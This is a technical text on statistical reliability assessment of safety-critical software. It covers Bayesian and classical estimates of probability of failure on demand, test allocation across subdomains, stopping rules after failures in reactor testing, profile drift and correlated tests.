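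Program structure can also guide the division into subdomains or operations. *Reliability Improvement and Assessment of Safety Critical Software* (Sui, 1998) uses paths through the code as subdomains, which is feasible because nuclear control software is typically small and simple. Williams suggests counting two operations as separate only if they differ by at least 100 lines of code.

Finer divisions require more usage data, because the assessor must estimate a probability for each subdomain. Coarser ones leave more for testers to decide, since the probability of "pipe break" does not specify which breaks to simulate. If the demands within each subdomain are the same at two plants, the assessor can also reuse the first plant's test results by combining them with the second plant's subdomain probabilities.

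In the two-stage profile above, a purely random test of 5,000 demands has a 95% chance of containing no large pipe break. The omission hardly affects the overall pfd, but a large break may be the accident that most needs a shutdown. Strigini and Littlewood consider a less extreme case, in which a subdomain accounts for 1% of demands and the software fails on a tenth of those and never elsewhere. The true pfd is therefore 0.001. If testers allocate 1,000 tests in proportion to the profile, the subdomain gets ten, and the testers have a 35% chance of seeing no failures and a 26% chance of seeing two or more.

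If the testers suspect the subdomain in advance, they can give it 100 tests instead, and will see between 6 and 15 failures about 90% of the time. To get the pfd, they multiply the observed proportion of failures by the subdomain's share of real use. Ten failures in 100 tests would give 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

Musa gives critical operations extra test cases according to how strict their failure-rate targets are. In the call-forwarding service, recovery from a hardware failure occurs once in a million operations, and its allowed failure rate is 4,000 times lower than that of the whole system. Multiplying 500 test cases by 0.000001 and by 4,000 gives two cases, which may find a gross fault but support almost no claim about reliability.

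A safety assessor can instead set a separate target for the dangerous scenario. To show with 99% confidence that the software fails on fewer than 1% of large breaks, the assessor needs 459 failure-free simulations of them, however rare they are in service.

### Stating how uncertain the profile is

A profile estimated from a short log is uncertain, and a wrong one can make the reliability estimate wrong. Tunctürk and colleagues express this uncertainty as an interval for each subdomain. Suppose that m_k of M logged demands fell in subdomain k. A Bayesian prior acts like s additional demands, of which a fraction t falls in the subdomain, and the expected probability of the subdomain is:

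E[p_k] = (m_k + s·t)/(s + M)

An assessor who cannot justify any particular value of t can let it range from 0 to 1. The expected probability then lies between:

m_k/(s + M) and (m_k + s)/(s + M)

The width of the interval is s/(s + M), so it shrinks as the log grows. Statisticians usually set s to 1 or 2.

In this example, a plant's log contains ten demands, seven from stopped pumps and three from power losses, and s is 2. The last column gives an assumed pfd for each kind of demand.

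| Scenario | Logged demands | Interval for its share | Assumed pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant pump stops | 7 | 0.583 to 0.750 | 0.0001 |
| Loss of outside power | 3 | 0.250 to 0.417 | 0.0002 |
| Pipe break | 0 | 0 to 0.167 | 0.01 |

The shares must add up to one, so they can't all be at their upper ends together. The overall pfd is lowest when the two extra demands are both stopped pumps, and highest when they are both pipe breaks:

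lowest: (9 × 0.0001 + 3 × 0.0002)/12 = 0.000125

highest: (7 × 0.0001 + 3 × 0.0002 + 2 × 0.01)/12 = 0.00178

The target of 0.001 lies between the two figures, so the assessor cannot claim it from this log. If the proportions stayed the same, the upper figure would fall below the target after 21 logged demands, or 21 years at one demand a year. After 100 logged demands, the upper figure would be 0.00032.

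A risk assessment can narrow the range much sooner. If analysts estimate that pipe breaks account for 0.1% of demands, stopped pumps for about 80% and power losses for about 20%, the pfd is about 0.00013. The assessor then relies on the analysts' figure for breaks, which ten logged demands are too few to confirm or refute. Without a log, the assessor can still vary the shares by judgement. Tunctürk and colleagues gave one of their two subdomains a share of 20%, then varied it from 5% to 35%. This widened the gap between their highest and lowest system failure probabilities from 0.026 to 0.038.

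The interval accounts for the choice of prior but not for sampling variation, so it is not a confidence bound. With no pipe breaks in ten demands, its upper end is 0.167 for s = 2 and 0.091 for s = 1, while the 95% upper confidence bound is 0.26. An assessor who wants a cautious figure for a scenario that has never occurred should not treat the upper end of the interval as the worst case.

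## Estimating reliability when the test shows no failures, and what to do if one occurs

If the software handles every demand drawn from the profile without failing, the maximum likelihood estimate of its pfd is zero, and a confidence bound gives only an upper limit. A probabilistic risk assessment needs a single figure for the software to multiply by the frequency of each accident, and ONR notes that such assessments typically use best estimates, not conservative bounds. Bayesian inference can provide a best estimate above zero.

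### The expected pfd after a clean test

An assessor who starts from a uniform prior treats all values of the pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A program whose pfd is p passes t tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, so the posterior density is proportional to (1 − p)ᵗ. Its mean is the expected pfd:

E[pfd] = ∫ p(1 − p)ᵗ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ᵗ dp = 1/(t + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result is known as Laplace's rule of succession. It equals the number of failures divided by the number of tests after adding two imaginary tests, one passed and one failed. The expected pfd is 0.5 before any testing, 0.001 after 998 clean tests and 0.00022 after 4,602.

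Showing an expected pfd of 0.001 therefore takes far less testing than showing with 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001, but it is a much weaker claim. After 998 clean tests, there is still a 37% probability that the pfd is above 0.001. The expected pfd is the right figure for the chance of failure on the next demand, but it is not a cautious upper limit on the pfd.

The price of insuring software depends on whether the insurer uses a confidence bound or the expected pfd. In *A Model for Assessing the Liability of Seemingly Correct Software*, Voas, Voas and Miller propose that an insurer multiply the possible loss by an upper confidence bound on the probability of failure, then add a profit. After a million clean runs, the bound at 95% confidence is about three in a million, so insuring against a loss of $1 million costs $3 a run before profit. At 99% confidence the price rises to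 nearly $5, although neither the software nor its record has changed. Using the expected pfd instead gives $1 a run, which is the average loss an insurer with a uniform prior should expect on the next run. The insurer can then add any safety margin as a separate, visible charge.

### Other priors

The uniform prior belongs to a family called the beta distributions, whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. The density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ and the mean is a/(a + b). The family is convenient because updating is simple addition. After t tests with r failures, the posterior is another beta distribution, with a + r in place of a and b + t − r in place of b. The expected pfd is then:

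E[pfd] = (a + r)/(a + b + t)

Setting a and b to 1 and r to 0 recovers Laplace's rule.

In *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992) introduced formulas of this kind for software with no observed failures. (This is Keith Miller, not the Miller who worked with Ariela Sofer on growth curves.) They treat the program as having a finite set of possible inputs, some of which make it fail. Their formulas combine random test results with a prior and the distribution of inputs, which need not be equally likely. They intended the formulas particularly for reusable and life-critical software.

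The two numbers in the prior have very different effects when nothing fails. The table below applies the formula to four priors.

| a | b | Expected pfd before testing | After 1,000 clean tests | After 100,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0010 | 0.000010 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.0010 | 0.000010 |
| 1 | 999 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.000010 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

The numbers a and b act like counts of imaginary failures and imaginary successes. After a long test without failures, b has little effect on the estimate because the real successes far outnumber the imaginary ones, but a still matters because there are no real failures to add to it. An assessor who chooses a = 0.1 instead of 1 gets an estimate about ten times lower, however long the test lasts.

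The second and fourth priors both have a mean of 0.1, but they give very different probabilities that the pfd is below 0.0001. Before the first test, this probability is 0.09% with a = 1 and b = 9, and 39% with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. A 39% probability needs support from evidence outside the test. Without that evidence, a = 1 is the safer choice.

### The estimate with several subdomains

A single figure for t ignores where in the profile the tests fell. If the profile divides the demands into subdomains, let pᵢ be the share of subdomain i and θᵢ the probability that the software fails on a random demand from it. The overall pfd is Σ pᵢθᵢ. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so an assessor with a separate uniform prior for each subdomain can apply Laplace's rule to each one. After tᵢ clean tests in subdomain i:

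E[pfd] = Σ pᵢ/(tᵢ + 2)

Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, use this sum to decide where to allocate tests.

Three subdomains have shares of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 in the operational profile, and 1,000 tests have run without failure. The table compares dividing the tests in proportion to the profile with dividing them to make the estimate as low as possible.

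| Share of demands | Tests in proportion to the profile | Contribution to the estimate | Tests for the lowest estimate | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 900 | 0.00100 | 705 | 0.00127 |
| 0.09 | 90 | 0.00098 | 222 | 0.00040 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.00083 | 73 | 0.00013 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0.0028 | 1,000 | 0.0018 |

With proportional testing, the rarest subdomain contributes almost as much to the estimated failure probability as the most common one. It had no failures, but its ten tests are too few to outweigh a prior with a mean failure probability of one half.

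One more clean test in subdomain i lowers the estimate by about pᵢ/(tᵢ + 2)². Under the proportional plan, an extra test in the rarest subdomain lowers it 63 times as much as one in the most common. Testers should therefore move tests from common subdomains to rarer ones until an extra test would lower the estimate equally in each, which happens when tᵢ + 2 is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. Bringing the estimate down to 0.001 takes about 2,930 clean tests in proportion to the profile, but about 1,810 with the square-root rule.

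Haensel and colleagues also weight each term by how likely a hazardous event is and how severe an accident would be. By the same reasoning, each subdomain's number of tests should then be proportional to the square root of the product of its share and its weight. If a failure in the rarest subdomain were 100 times as harmful as one elsewhere, that subdomain should get about 445 of the 1,000 tests instead of 73.

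If failures occur during the test, each term pᵢ/(tᵢ + 2) in the sum becomes pᵢ(rᵢ + 1)/(tᵢ + 2), where rᵢ is the number of failures in subdomain i. With the square-root plan, a single failure raises the estimate from 0.0018 to 0.0019 if it occurs in the rarest subdomain, or to 0.0031 if it occurs in the most common one. These estimates apply to the software before it is corrected.

### Why finer divisions raise the estimate

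If the assessor had treated the same 1,000 tests as one group, Laplace's rule would have given 1/1,002, or 0.0010. Dividing them into three subdomains nearly tripled the estimate, although the software, the tests and the results were identical. With k equally likely subdomains and t tests spread evenly among them, the formula becomes:

E[pfd] = k/(t + 2k)

For 1,000 clean tests, that is 0.0098 with ten subdomains, 0.083 with 100 and 0.33 with 1,000.

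The increase comes from the priors, which give each subdomain an expected failure probability of 0.5 before testing. Only tests of that subdomain lower that probability. Each prior is equivalent to two imaginary tests, one of them a failure, so 100 subdomains add 100 imaginary failures.

Separate uniform priors also imply a strong belief about the program as a whole. The overall pfd is an average of the θᵢ, and an average of many independent uniform quantities is almost certain to lie near the middle of their range. With 100 equal subdomains, the implied prior for the pfd has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.029. Before the first test, the assessor is in effect nearly certain that the software fails on between 40% and 60% of demands, which no engineer believes about a shutdown system.

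Assuming independent priors makes the problem worse, because correct responses to one type of event then do not change the estimate for another. If the software has handled 900 stopped pumps correctly, most engineers would expect it to have a better than even chance of handling its first power loss, because the same code reads the sensors and releases the rods.

Some priors undo the effect. If the prior for each subdomain has a and b both equal to pᵢ, and the tests follow the profile, the sum is again exactly 1/(t + 2), however many subdomains there are. But this prior is a strange belief about a rare subdomain. For a share of 0.01, it gives a probability of about 95% that the software fails there on either fewer than 1% or more than 99% of demands. An assessor might accept that for code that either handles a case or omits it, but not for a control algorithm whose errors vary by degrees.

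The subdomain estimate is most useful when there are only a few subdomains and the assessor regards them as separate problems. The division should be settled before testing, because otherwise a supplier could lower the estimate by merging subdomains after seeing the results.

### A reactor test that might fail

The cases so far involve either a test with no failures or an updated estimate for an unchanged program. In a safety-critical system, a failure normally forces a change to the program. Littlewood and Wright met this problem in discussions about the primary protection system of a nuclear reactor, the system with the pfd target of 0.001 described earlier. The licensing process relied on qualitative arguments, but the utility separately volunteered to demonstrate statistically to the regulator that the system met its target. ONR still takes a similar view. In its guide, it highly recommends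 statistical testing but wants the case for safety-critical software to rest primarily on deterministic methods, with testing in support.

If one demand had failed, the statistics alone would have allowed testing to continue on the same version, since one failure in 6,636 demands also supports a bound of 0.001 with 99% confidence. The regulator would not have accepted that, because it would have meant licensing a system with a known fault. The developers would have had to correct the fault, and the parties would have had to agree on a new test.

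Korhonen, Pulkkinen and Haapanen (1997), in *Statistical reliability assessment of software-based systems*, a study ordered by the Finnish nuclear regulator, list what the assessor should ask about the failure itself:

- What caused the error, and do similar errors probably exist elsewhere in the system?
- Did it stop the system from performing its main functions?
- Does it recur when testers repeat the same test case?

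They also consider a failure caused by the specification, where the program did what the specification required. They would probably count it, since it casts doubt on the development process. The assessor should agree on these definitions before testing starts, when nobody knows which definition would help the software pass.

Korhonen and colleagues think the next test certainly can't use the number of demands originally planned, but ask whether to count the good experience before the failure or start afresh. The regulator in the reactor case favoured starting afresh with the same test, counting only demands since the correction. Tal, McCollin and Bendell, in *Reliability Demonstration for Safety-Critical Systems*, also restart from zero, because they regard the corrected version as a different product.

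### Why repeating the same test is not always conservative

A fresh start ignores the failure as well as the earlier successes, so it is less strict than it looks. A failure on the first demand suggests that the team that built the system is less capable, or the problem harder, than the assessor had assumed, and the same team has now written the correction.

Littlewood and Wright quantify this by assuming that the correction left the pfd unchanged. The demands before and after the correction then form one record. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the pfd after r failures in N demands is a beta distribution with a = r + 1 and b = N − r + 1. If the first demand fails and the next 4,602 succeed, the probability that the pfd is below 0.001 is 94.4%, short of the required 99%. If the failure comes at demand 1,200 and the next 4,602 succeed, the probability is 98%.

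Repeating the test also gives poor software several chances to pass. A program with a pfd of exactly 0.001 has a 1% chance of passing a test of 4,602 demands. If the developers' corrections never improve it and up to ten attempts are allowed, its chance of passing at least once is 9.6%. That chance approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, as it does for any program with a pfd below 1.

### Stopping rules for a bound on the pfd

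Alternatively, the assessor can calculate before testing begins how many demands the whole record must contain for each number of failures. For a probability of at least 99% that the pfd is below 0.001, the record must contain 4,602 demands if there are no failures, 6,635 if there is one and 8,402 if there are two, including the failed demands. After each failure and correction, the next test must run without failure until the record reaches the new total.

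Suppose the first failure comes at demand 1,200. The corrected software then needs 6,635 − 1,200 = 5,435 more demands without a failure. (Littlewood and Wright print 5,335, an arithmetic error.) If a second failure comes after 2,500 of these, the total is 3,700 demands, and the next version needs 8,402 − 3,700 = 4,702 more without a failure.

How demanding the second test is depends on when the failure happened:

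| First failure at demand | Failure-free demands then needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 1,200 | 5,435 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

The next test is longer than the original if the software fails before demand 2,033 and shorter if it fails later, because the long run of successes by then outweighs the failure.

The totals depend only on the numbers of demands and failures, not on their order. This helped in the reactor case, where it was convenient to run all the demands of one accident scenario before starting the next. Testers who batch demands this way have to finish all 4,602 even if one fails, because a different failure might have come first in a random order. If one demand has failed, they correct the fault and run a further 2,033, drawn from the whole profile. One more failure among those would require another 1,767 demands.

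Littlewood and Wright prove that the classical totals are always one higher, so Tal and colleagues list 6,636 demands for one failure and 8,403 for two. The classical totals are also interpreted differently, because a classical confidence level applies to a test whose length and number of permitted failures are fixed in advance, but a rule that extends the test after a failure gives the software more than one chance to pass.

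Tal and colleagues recommend the method, but their published simulation shows the effect. They required a pfd below 0.001 with 95% confidence and allowed up to two failures in about 6,300 tests of one unchanged version. Software with a pfd of exactly 0.001 should then pass at most 5% of the time. It passed in 11 of 100 simulated histories, and an exact calculation gives about 9%. For the reactor totals, the chance that such software passes is 1% with no failures permitted, about 2% with two permitted, and 3% with three fresh starts.

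An assessor who wants a guaranteed error rate therefore has to allow for the extra chances. The Bayesian probability needs no such adjustment because it depends on the test results and the prior, not on the stopping plan, but the assessor has to be able to defend the prior.

### Requiring a prediction instead of a bound

A plant operator wants to know whether the system will work every time the plant needs it. Littlewood and Wright therefore prefer a requirement on future operation, such as a 99% probability that the next 46 demands produce no failure. For a plant with one demand a year, 46 demands roughly cover its working life.

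With a uniform prior and N clean tests, the probability that the next m demands are also free of failures is:

(N + 1)/(N + 1 + m)

For N = 4,602 and m = 46, this is 4,603/4,649, or 99.01%. Littlewood and Wright chose 46 for this reason, so that the new requirement and the bound on the pfd would both start with a test of 4,602 demands. If one of the N demands failed, the expression gains a second factor:

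(N + 1)/(N + 1 + m) × N/(N + m)

Both factors are below one, so each has to be closer to one than before, which requires N to roughly double. Each further failure adds another factor of almost the same size. The table compares the totals for the two kinds of requirement and gives the expected pfd, (r + 1)/(N + 2), of software that has just passed.

| Failures so far | Total demands for the bound | Expected pfd on passing | Total demands for the prediction | Expected pfd on passing |
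|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 0.00022 | 4,602 | 0.00022 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 0.00030 | 9,229 | 0.00022 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 0.00036 | 13,855 | 0.00022 |
| 5 | 13,104 | 0.00046 | 27,734 | 0.00022 |
| 9 | 18,778 | 0.00053 | 46,239 | 0.00022 |

The bound allows a higher expected pfd after each failure, because a longer test record reduces the assessor's uncertainty, and software with a higher expected pfd can then still have a 99% probability of being under the limit. The prediction keeps the expected pfd constant, because the expected pfd determines the chance of completing the next 46 demands without failure.

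A failure at demand 1,200 now requires 9,229 − 1,200 = 8,029 more demands instead of 5,435. Even if the first failure occurs on the last demand of the original test, 4,602, the next test must run for 4,627 demands, slightly more than the original. Littlewood and Wright prove that for any prediction covering more than one demand, the next test is never shorter than the original, however late the failure occurs. The extra testing required grows with the number of demands the prediction covers. A requirement for 1,000 failure-free demands with 82% probability also starts at 4,602 test demands, but the total rises to 9,681 after one failure and 14,766 after two.

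For software that runs continuously, the formula is even simpler. If r failures have occurred in t₀ hours of testing, a uniform prior for the failure rate gives:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = (t₀/(t₀ + t))ʳ⁺¹

With no failures, this is the result t₀/(t₀ + t) derived earlier. A 99% chance of surviving the next 46.5 hours requires 4,605 hours of testing with no failures, 9,234 with one and 13,862 with two, so each failure adds about 4,628 hours.

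None of these rules guarantees that testing will end. Software that keeps failing may never reach the total amount of testing required, because that total rises with each failure, and the parties then have to give up on it. If testing instead started afresh after each failure, the same software would eventually pass.

### How much the uniform prior helps

The precise shape of the uniform prior helps the software pass, even though the prior looks pessimistic, with an expected pfd of 0.5 and a 99.99% probability that the pfd is above 0.0001. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, recalculated the totals for 46 failure-free demands using conservative Bayesian inference. They kept only the uniform prior's probabilities that the pfd is below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. Of all the priors with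 those three probabilities, they used the one least favourable to the software.

| Failures so far | Total demands with the uniform prior | Total demands with the least favourable prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

With no failures, the test becomes ten times longer, slightly longer than the 46,000 demands of the Sizewell B test. The uniform prior spreads its probability over the whole range up to 1. Most of that range describes software so bad that a few dozen tests would expose it, so a clean test quickly rules it out. With no failures, the least favourable prior instead puts nearly all its probability on a pfd of about 0.00024. Software with that pfd just misses the requirement and is hard to tell from acceptable software in a few thousand demands.

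The figure of 4,602 depends on terrible software being as plausible as slightly inadequate software, an assumption that cannot be checked against the data. For a system that has already passed years of reviews and debug testing, slightly inadequate software is surely more plausible. This is a reason to treat 4,602 as a minimum, though few assessors would believe in a prior concentrated on a single bad value either.

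### What the rules assume about the correction

A growth model assumes that correcting the fault behind the failure at demand 1,200 improved the software, and an assessor who believed that the program had only one fault would now put the pfd at zero. Under the stopping rules, the correction does not change the expected pfd, which is 2/1,202, or 0.0017, both before and after.

Okamura and colleagues (2004), in a conference paper in Japanese, object that ignoring corrections makes Miller's method underestimate reliability. They simulated a program with 100 possible inputs, of which 50 caused failures. In one version of the simulation, testers tried each input once and corrected every failure. By the end the program was perfect, but the uncorrected formula gave (50 + 1)/(100 + 2), an expected pfd of 0.5. Their remedy is to apply the estimate only to inputs that nobody has tried yet. If the program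 has M possible inputs and testers have run t different ones, the expected pfd becomes:

E[pfd] = (M − t)/M × (r + 1)/(t + 2)

This makes a great difference for 100 inputs but practically none for a shutdown system, which has an enormous number of possible demands. With as few as a billion possible demands and 5,000 tests, the first factor is 0.999995. The remedy assumes that a correction repairs only the one input that failed. A good correction usually repairs many similar inputs, but the assessor seldom knows how many.

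Littlewood and Wright defend giving no credit for a correction on the grounds that the size of the removed fault is unknown. Faults varied widely in size in Adams's data, so this one may have been large or tiny. The test record sets no lower limit on the improvement from removing it, so zero is the only cautious figure, provided the correction did no harm.

If the correction did harm, the rules are not cautious enough. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their calculations assume the pfd stays the same throughout and make no allowance for a correction that adds a new and larger fault. Regression testing, in which developers rerun old tests after a change, should reveal a correction that didn't work, but it may miss a new fault elsewhere.

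The danger is greatest when the bound rule shortens the next test. After a failure at demand 4,602, the delivered version has to pass only 2,033 demands of its own. If the correction introduced a fault that causes failure on one demand in a thousand, this test has a 13% chance of missing it. With the 4,627 demands that the prediction requires, the chance is 1%. At 99% confidence, 2,033 failure-free demands alone support a bound no lower than 0.0023.

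An assessor who has agreed to a bound on the pfd can reduce this danger by applying both rules to the corrected version. Testing then continues until it reaches the new total and includes at least 4,602 demands since the last correction. After a failure at demand 1,200, this takes 5,435 more demands. After a failure at demand 4,000, it takes 4,602 more, although 2,635 would be enough to reach the new total. The prediction requirement already guarantees at least 4,602 demands on the final version, which is another reason to prefer it.

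## When the test does not match real use

The estimates above assume that the test demands resemble real ones, that their outcomes are independent, and that the oracle detects every failure. A test with no failures looks the same whether or not these assumptions hold, so the assessor has to check each one separately.

### When use changes after the test

In the earlier example with three subdomains, the software passed 1,000 tests allocated in proportion to usage shares of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Suppose those shares then change to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

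| Clean tests | Old share | Contribution to the estimate | New share | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.90 | 0.0010 | 0.50 | 0.0006 |
| 90 | 0.09 | 0.0010 | 0.30 | 0.0033 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 0.0167 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0028 | 1 | 0.0205 |

The expected pfd rises sevenfold, from about 0.0028 to about 0.020, although the software is the same and no test has failed. Four fifths of the new figure comes from the subdomain with only ten tests. To bring the estimate back to 0.0028, testers need about 335 more failure-free tests, 150 in the second subdomain and 185 in the third. Under the square-root plan, which gave the rarest subdomain 73 tests instead of ten, the estimate rises less, from 0.0018 to 0.0047.

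A log of real demands can reveal such a change quickly. The chance that 50 demands include three or more from the rarest subdomain is 1.4% under the old profile and 99.9% under the new one. But a reactor with one demand a year takes 50 years to produce that log, so its operators have to watch for possible causes of a change instead, such as new pumps or a different maintenance schedule.

### A confidence bound for a different profile

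An assessor who prefers confidence bounds can also reuse old tests under a new profile. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give a simple formula for this. Suppose that the software passed nᵢ tests in subdomain i, which makes up a share pᵢ of the new use, and fails there with an unknown probability qᵢ. The chance of a clean test is the product of all the terms (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ. The bound with confidence 1 − α is the largest overall pfd, Σ pᵢqᵢ, for which this chance is still at least α. Since (1 − q)ⁿ is never more than e^(−qn), the qᵢ must satisfy:

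Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ ln(1/α)

The right-hand side works like a budget, which is 4.6 at 99% confidence. Each unit of qᵢ costs nᵢ and adds pᵢ to the overall pfd, so the worst case spends the whole budget on the subdomain with the fewest tests for its share. The bound is therefore:

bound = max(pᵢ/nᵢ) · ln(1/α)

If the tests match the new profile, every pᵢ/nᵢ equals 1/N, where N is the total number of tests, and the formula gives the usual bound. Otherwise the formula multiplies the usual bound by the largest ratio of a subdomain's share of use to its share of the tests. In the example, that ratio is 0.20/0.01 = 20, so the 99% bound rises from 0.0046 to 0.092.

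Bishop and Povyakalo also express this as a loss of relevant tests. Dividing the 1,000 tests by 20 leaves 50, with 25, 15 and 10 from the three subdomains. This is the largest subset of the tests already run that matches the new proportions.

The formula overstates the bound when the worst subdomain has few tests. For the example above, an exact calculation gives 0.074. In Bishop and Povyakalo's own example, software passes 3,000 tests across five subdomains, which supports a bound of 0.001 on the probability of failure per demand, with 95% confidence. One subdomain had only six tests. If its share of use rises from 0.2% to 10.2%, the exact bound becomes 0.040, while the formula gives 0.051.

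Adding tests of rare classes is an easy precaution. If a class's share might be Δp higher than expected, testers can add N · Δp tests of that class. In this example, a possible error of 0.1 means 300 extra tests. Adding them only to the class with six tests lowers the worst-case bound to about 0.0023. Adding 300 tests to every class increases the total number of tests by half and keeps the bound at 0.001, as long as no share rises by more than 0.1.

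Guarding against smaller errors in the profile takes far fewer extra tests. A pfd bound of 0.001 at 99% confidence requires about 4,600 tests. If there are 50 very rare classes, running at least five tests on each adds at most 250 more. Each class can then make up as much as 0.1% of use without raising the bound.

If the assessor knows only that no class makes up more than a share p_max of use, every class needs (p_max/target) · ln(1/α) tests. With 20 classes that each make up at most 10% of use, each class needs 461 tests. The total is 9,220, about twice as many as with a known profile.

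Such an adjustment doesn't help with a class of demands that nobody tested. The assessor must then allow for the software always failing on that class, which adds the class's whole share of demands to the bound. The method also assumes that the demands within a class stay the same. If pipe breaks still make up 0.1% of demands but now occur in a different part of the plant, the old tests may be irrelevant.

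### Following vehicles into a new city

Haensel and colleagues designed a scheme for autonomous vehicles, which log demands fast enough for testers to update the profile as use changes. Every vehicle sends its driving data to the manufacturer, which counts the demands in each subdomain. If oᵢ of O earlier demands and uᵢ of U new ones fell in subdomain i, its updated share is:

pᵢ′ = (oᵢ + uᵢ)/(O + U)

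The manufacturer then recalculates the estimated risk. It can run extra tests only when the estimate exceeds a limit, run a fixed number every cycle in the subdomains where they lower the estimate most, or do both. Extra tests go only to subdomains whose share has grown.

The researchers tried the scheme in a simulation in which a car drove more than 6,334 kilometres on street maps of Lübeck in Germany and Chandigarh in India. A clustering algorithm sorted the car's situations into 200 subdomains. The hazard was a burst tyre. The driving data came only from Lübeck at first and gradually became an even mixture of the two cities.

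With no extra tests, the estimated risk climbed steadily. A constant programme of extra tests, which the paper describes as 200 on top of an initial 1.8 million, kept the risk within the limit for a while but not to the end. When the manufacturer added tests only to stay within the limit, it needed almost none during the Lübeck period, many during the transition and fewer as the profile settled. Combining this strategy with the constant programme kept the risk lower and corrected sharp rises faster.

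The simulation tests the calculation rather than the vehicles, because the formula counts every extra test as a success. The stated limit of 0.0001 makes sense only as the probability of failure once a tyre has burst. Haensel and colleagues assume one burst tyre in about 3.3 million demands, and multiplying the probability of failure by that frequency would put the risk below the limit before any testing.

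Pooling the data creates a more serious problem for people in the new city. Suppose the fleet has logged a million demands in Lübeck and 10,000 in Chandigarh, and one kind of junction accounts for 20% of demands in Chandigarh and none in Lübeck. In the pooled profile, its share is 2,000/1,010,000, or about 0.2%, which is 100 times too low for the vehicles in Chandigarh. A separate profile for each city would avoid this. Haensel and colleagues suggest giving more weight to recent data as a future improvement. With either approach, the manufacturer learns about the new city only after vehicles have started driving there.

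### Tests that succeed or fail together

Tests are not independent when the outcome of one affects the outcome of the next, or when the two outcomes share a cause. A program that corrupts its own memory may keep failing until someone restarts it, and a vehicle that drives into bad weather encounters a series of similar, difficult cases.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe such tests with a model that Klotz published in 1973. It has two unknowns, the pfd p and the probability k that a failure is followed immediately by another failure. For the pfd to stay the same from one test to the next, a success must be followed by a failure with probability (1 − k)p/(1 − p). This gives:

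P(n tests without a failure) = (1 − p) · (1 − (1 − k)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

If k equals p, a failure does not make the next one more likely, and the formula reduces to the usual (1 − p)ⁿ. If k is larger, failures come in clusters separated by long stretches without failures. The table shows how this clustering affects the results of a 4,603-demand test on software with a pfd of exactly 0.001.

| Probability that a failure follows a failure | Chance of passing the whole test |
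|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent tests) | 1% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 63% |
| 1 | 99.9% |

With k = 0.5, failures come in runs of two on average, so the 4,603 tests provide about as much evidence as 2,300 independent tests. An assessor who knew k could compensate by running more tests, but a series of tests with no failures cannot show whether failures would cluster.

Salako and Zhao therefore ask the assessor to state a degree of doubt about independence, and use conservative Bayesian inference to distribute that doubt in the least favorable way. In their example, a nuclear protection system has a target pfd of 0.0001. Three assessors with different beta priors are 60%, 63% and 83% confident before testing that the software meets it. Each assigns a 5% probability to positive correlation, in which failures cluster, and 5% to negative correlation, in which they tend to alternate with successes.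 The following table is calculated for the assessor who starts with 63% confidence, whose prior has a = 1 and b = 10,000.

| Clean tests | Confidence in the target if tests are independent | Confidence with the doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 46,000 | 99.6% | 78% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 17% |

With the doubts included, confidence peaks and then falls towards zero, even though every test succeeds. In the worst case, the 5% doubt applies to software with a pfd slightly above 0.0001 whose tests all have the same outcome. This software passes a test of any length with a probability of 0.9999. Software that easily meets the target but still has faults is much less likely to pass a very long test. With a pfd of 0.00001, for instance, it has only a 0.005% chance of passing a million independent tests. An extremely long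 clean record therefore begins to suggest a problem with the test, such as demands that are all easy or an oracle that misses failures. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". Doubts about negative correlation have almost no effect when nothing fails.

Confidence does not collapse if the software might have no faults at all, which is plausible for a simple protection system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 70% confident of this before testing. Clean tests now always raise confidence in the target, but only up to a limit:

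θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ)

Here θ is the initial confidence that the software has no faults, b is the target pfd and φ is the probability of positive correlation. With θ = 0.7, b = 0.0001 and φ = 0.05, the assessor's confidence cannot exceed 93%. Reaching 99% with the same θ and b would require φ below about 0.007.

After 100,000 tests without a failure, an assessor with the same 70% confidence that the software is fault-free, and no doubt that the tests are independent, can claim with 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.000037. If the 70% confidence is only that the pfd is at most 0.00001, the bound is 0.000047. Salako and Zhao report that a 0.35% probability of positive correlation between test results raises this second bound to 0.1, more than 2,000 times higher. The same doubt would raise the first bound only to about 0.000044, because fault-free software would pass any number of tests.

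The assumption of independence does little harm when the test is short, doubt about it is very small, or the assessor has strong earlier evidence. A few isolated failures can eventually support more confidence than none, because they show that the tests do not all have the same outcome. This is of little use for a reactor, where developers would have to correct the software after the first failure.

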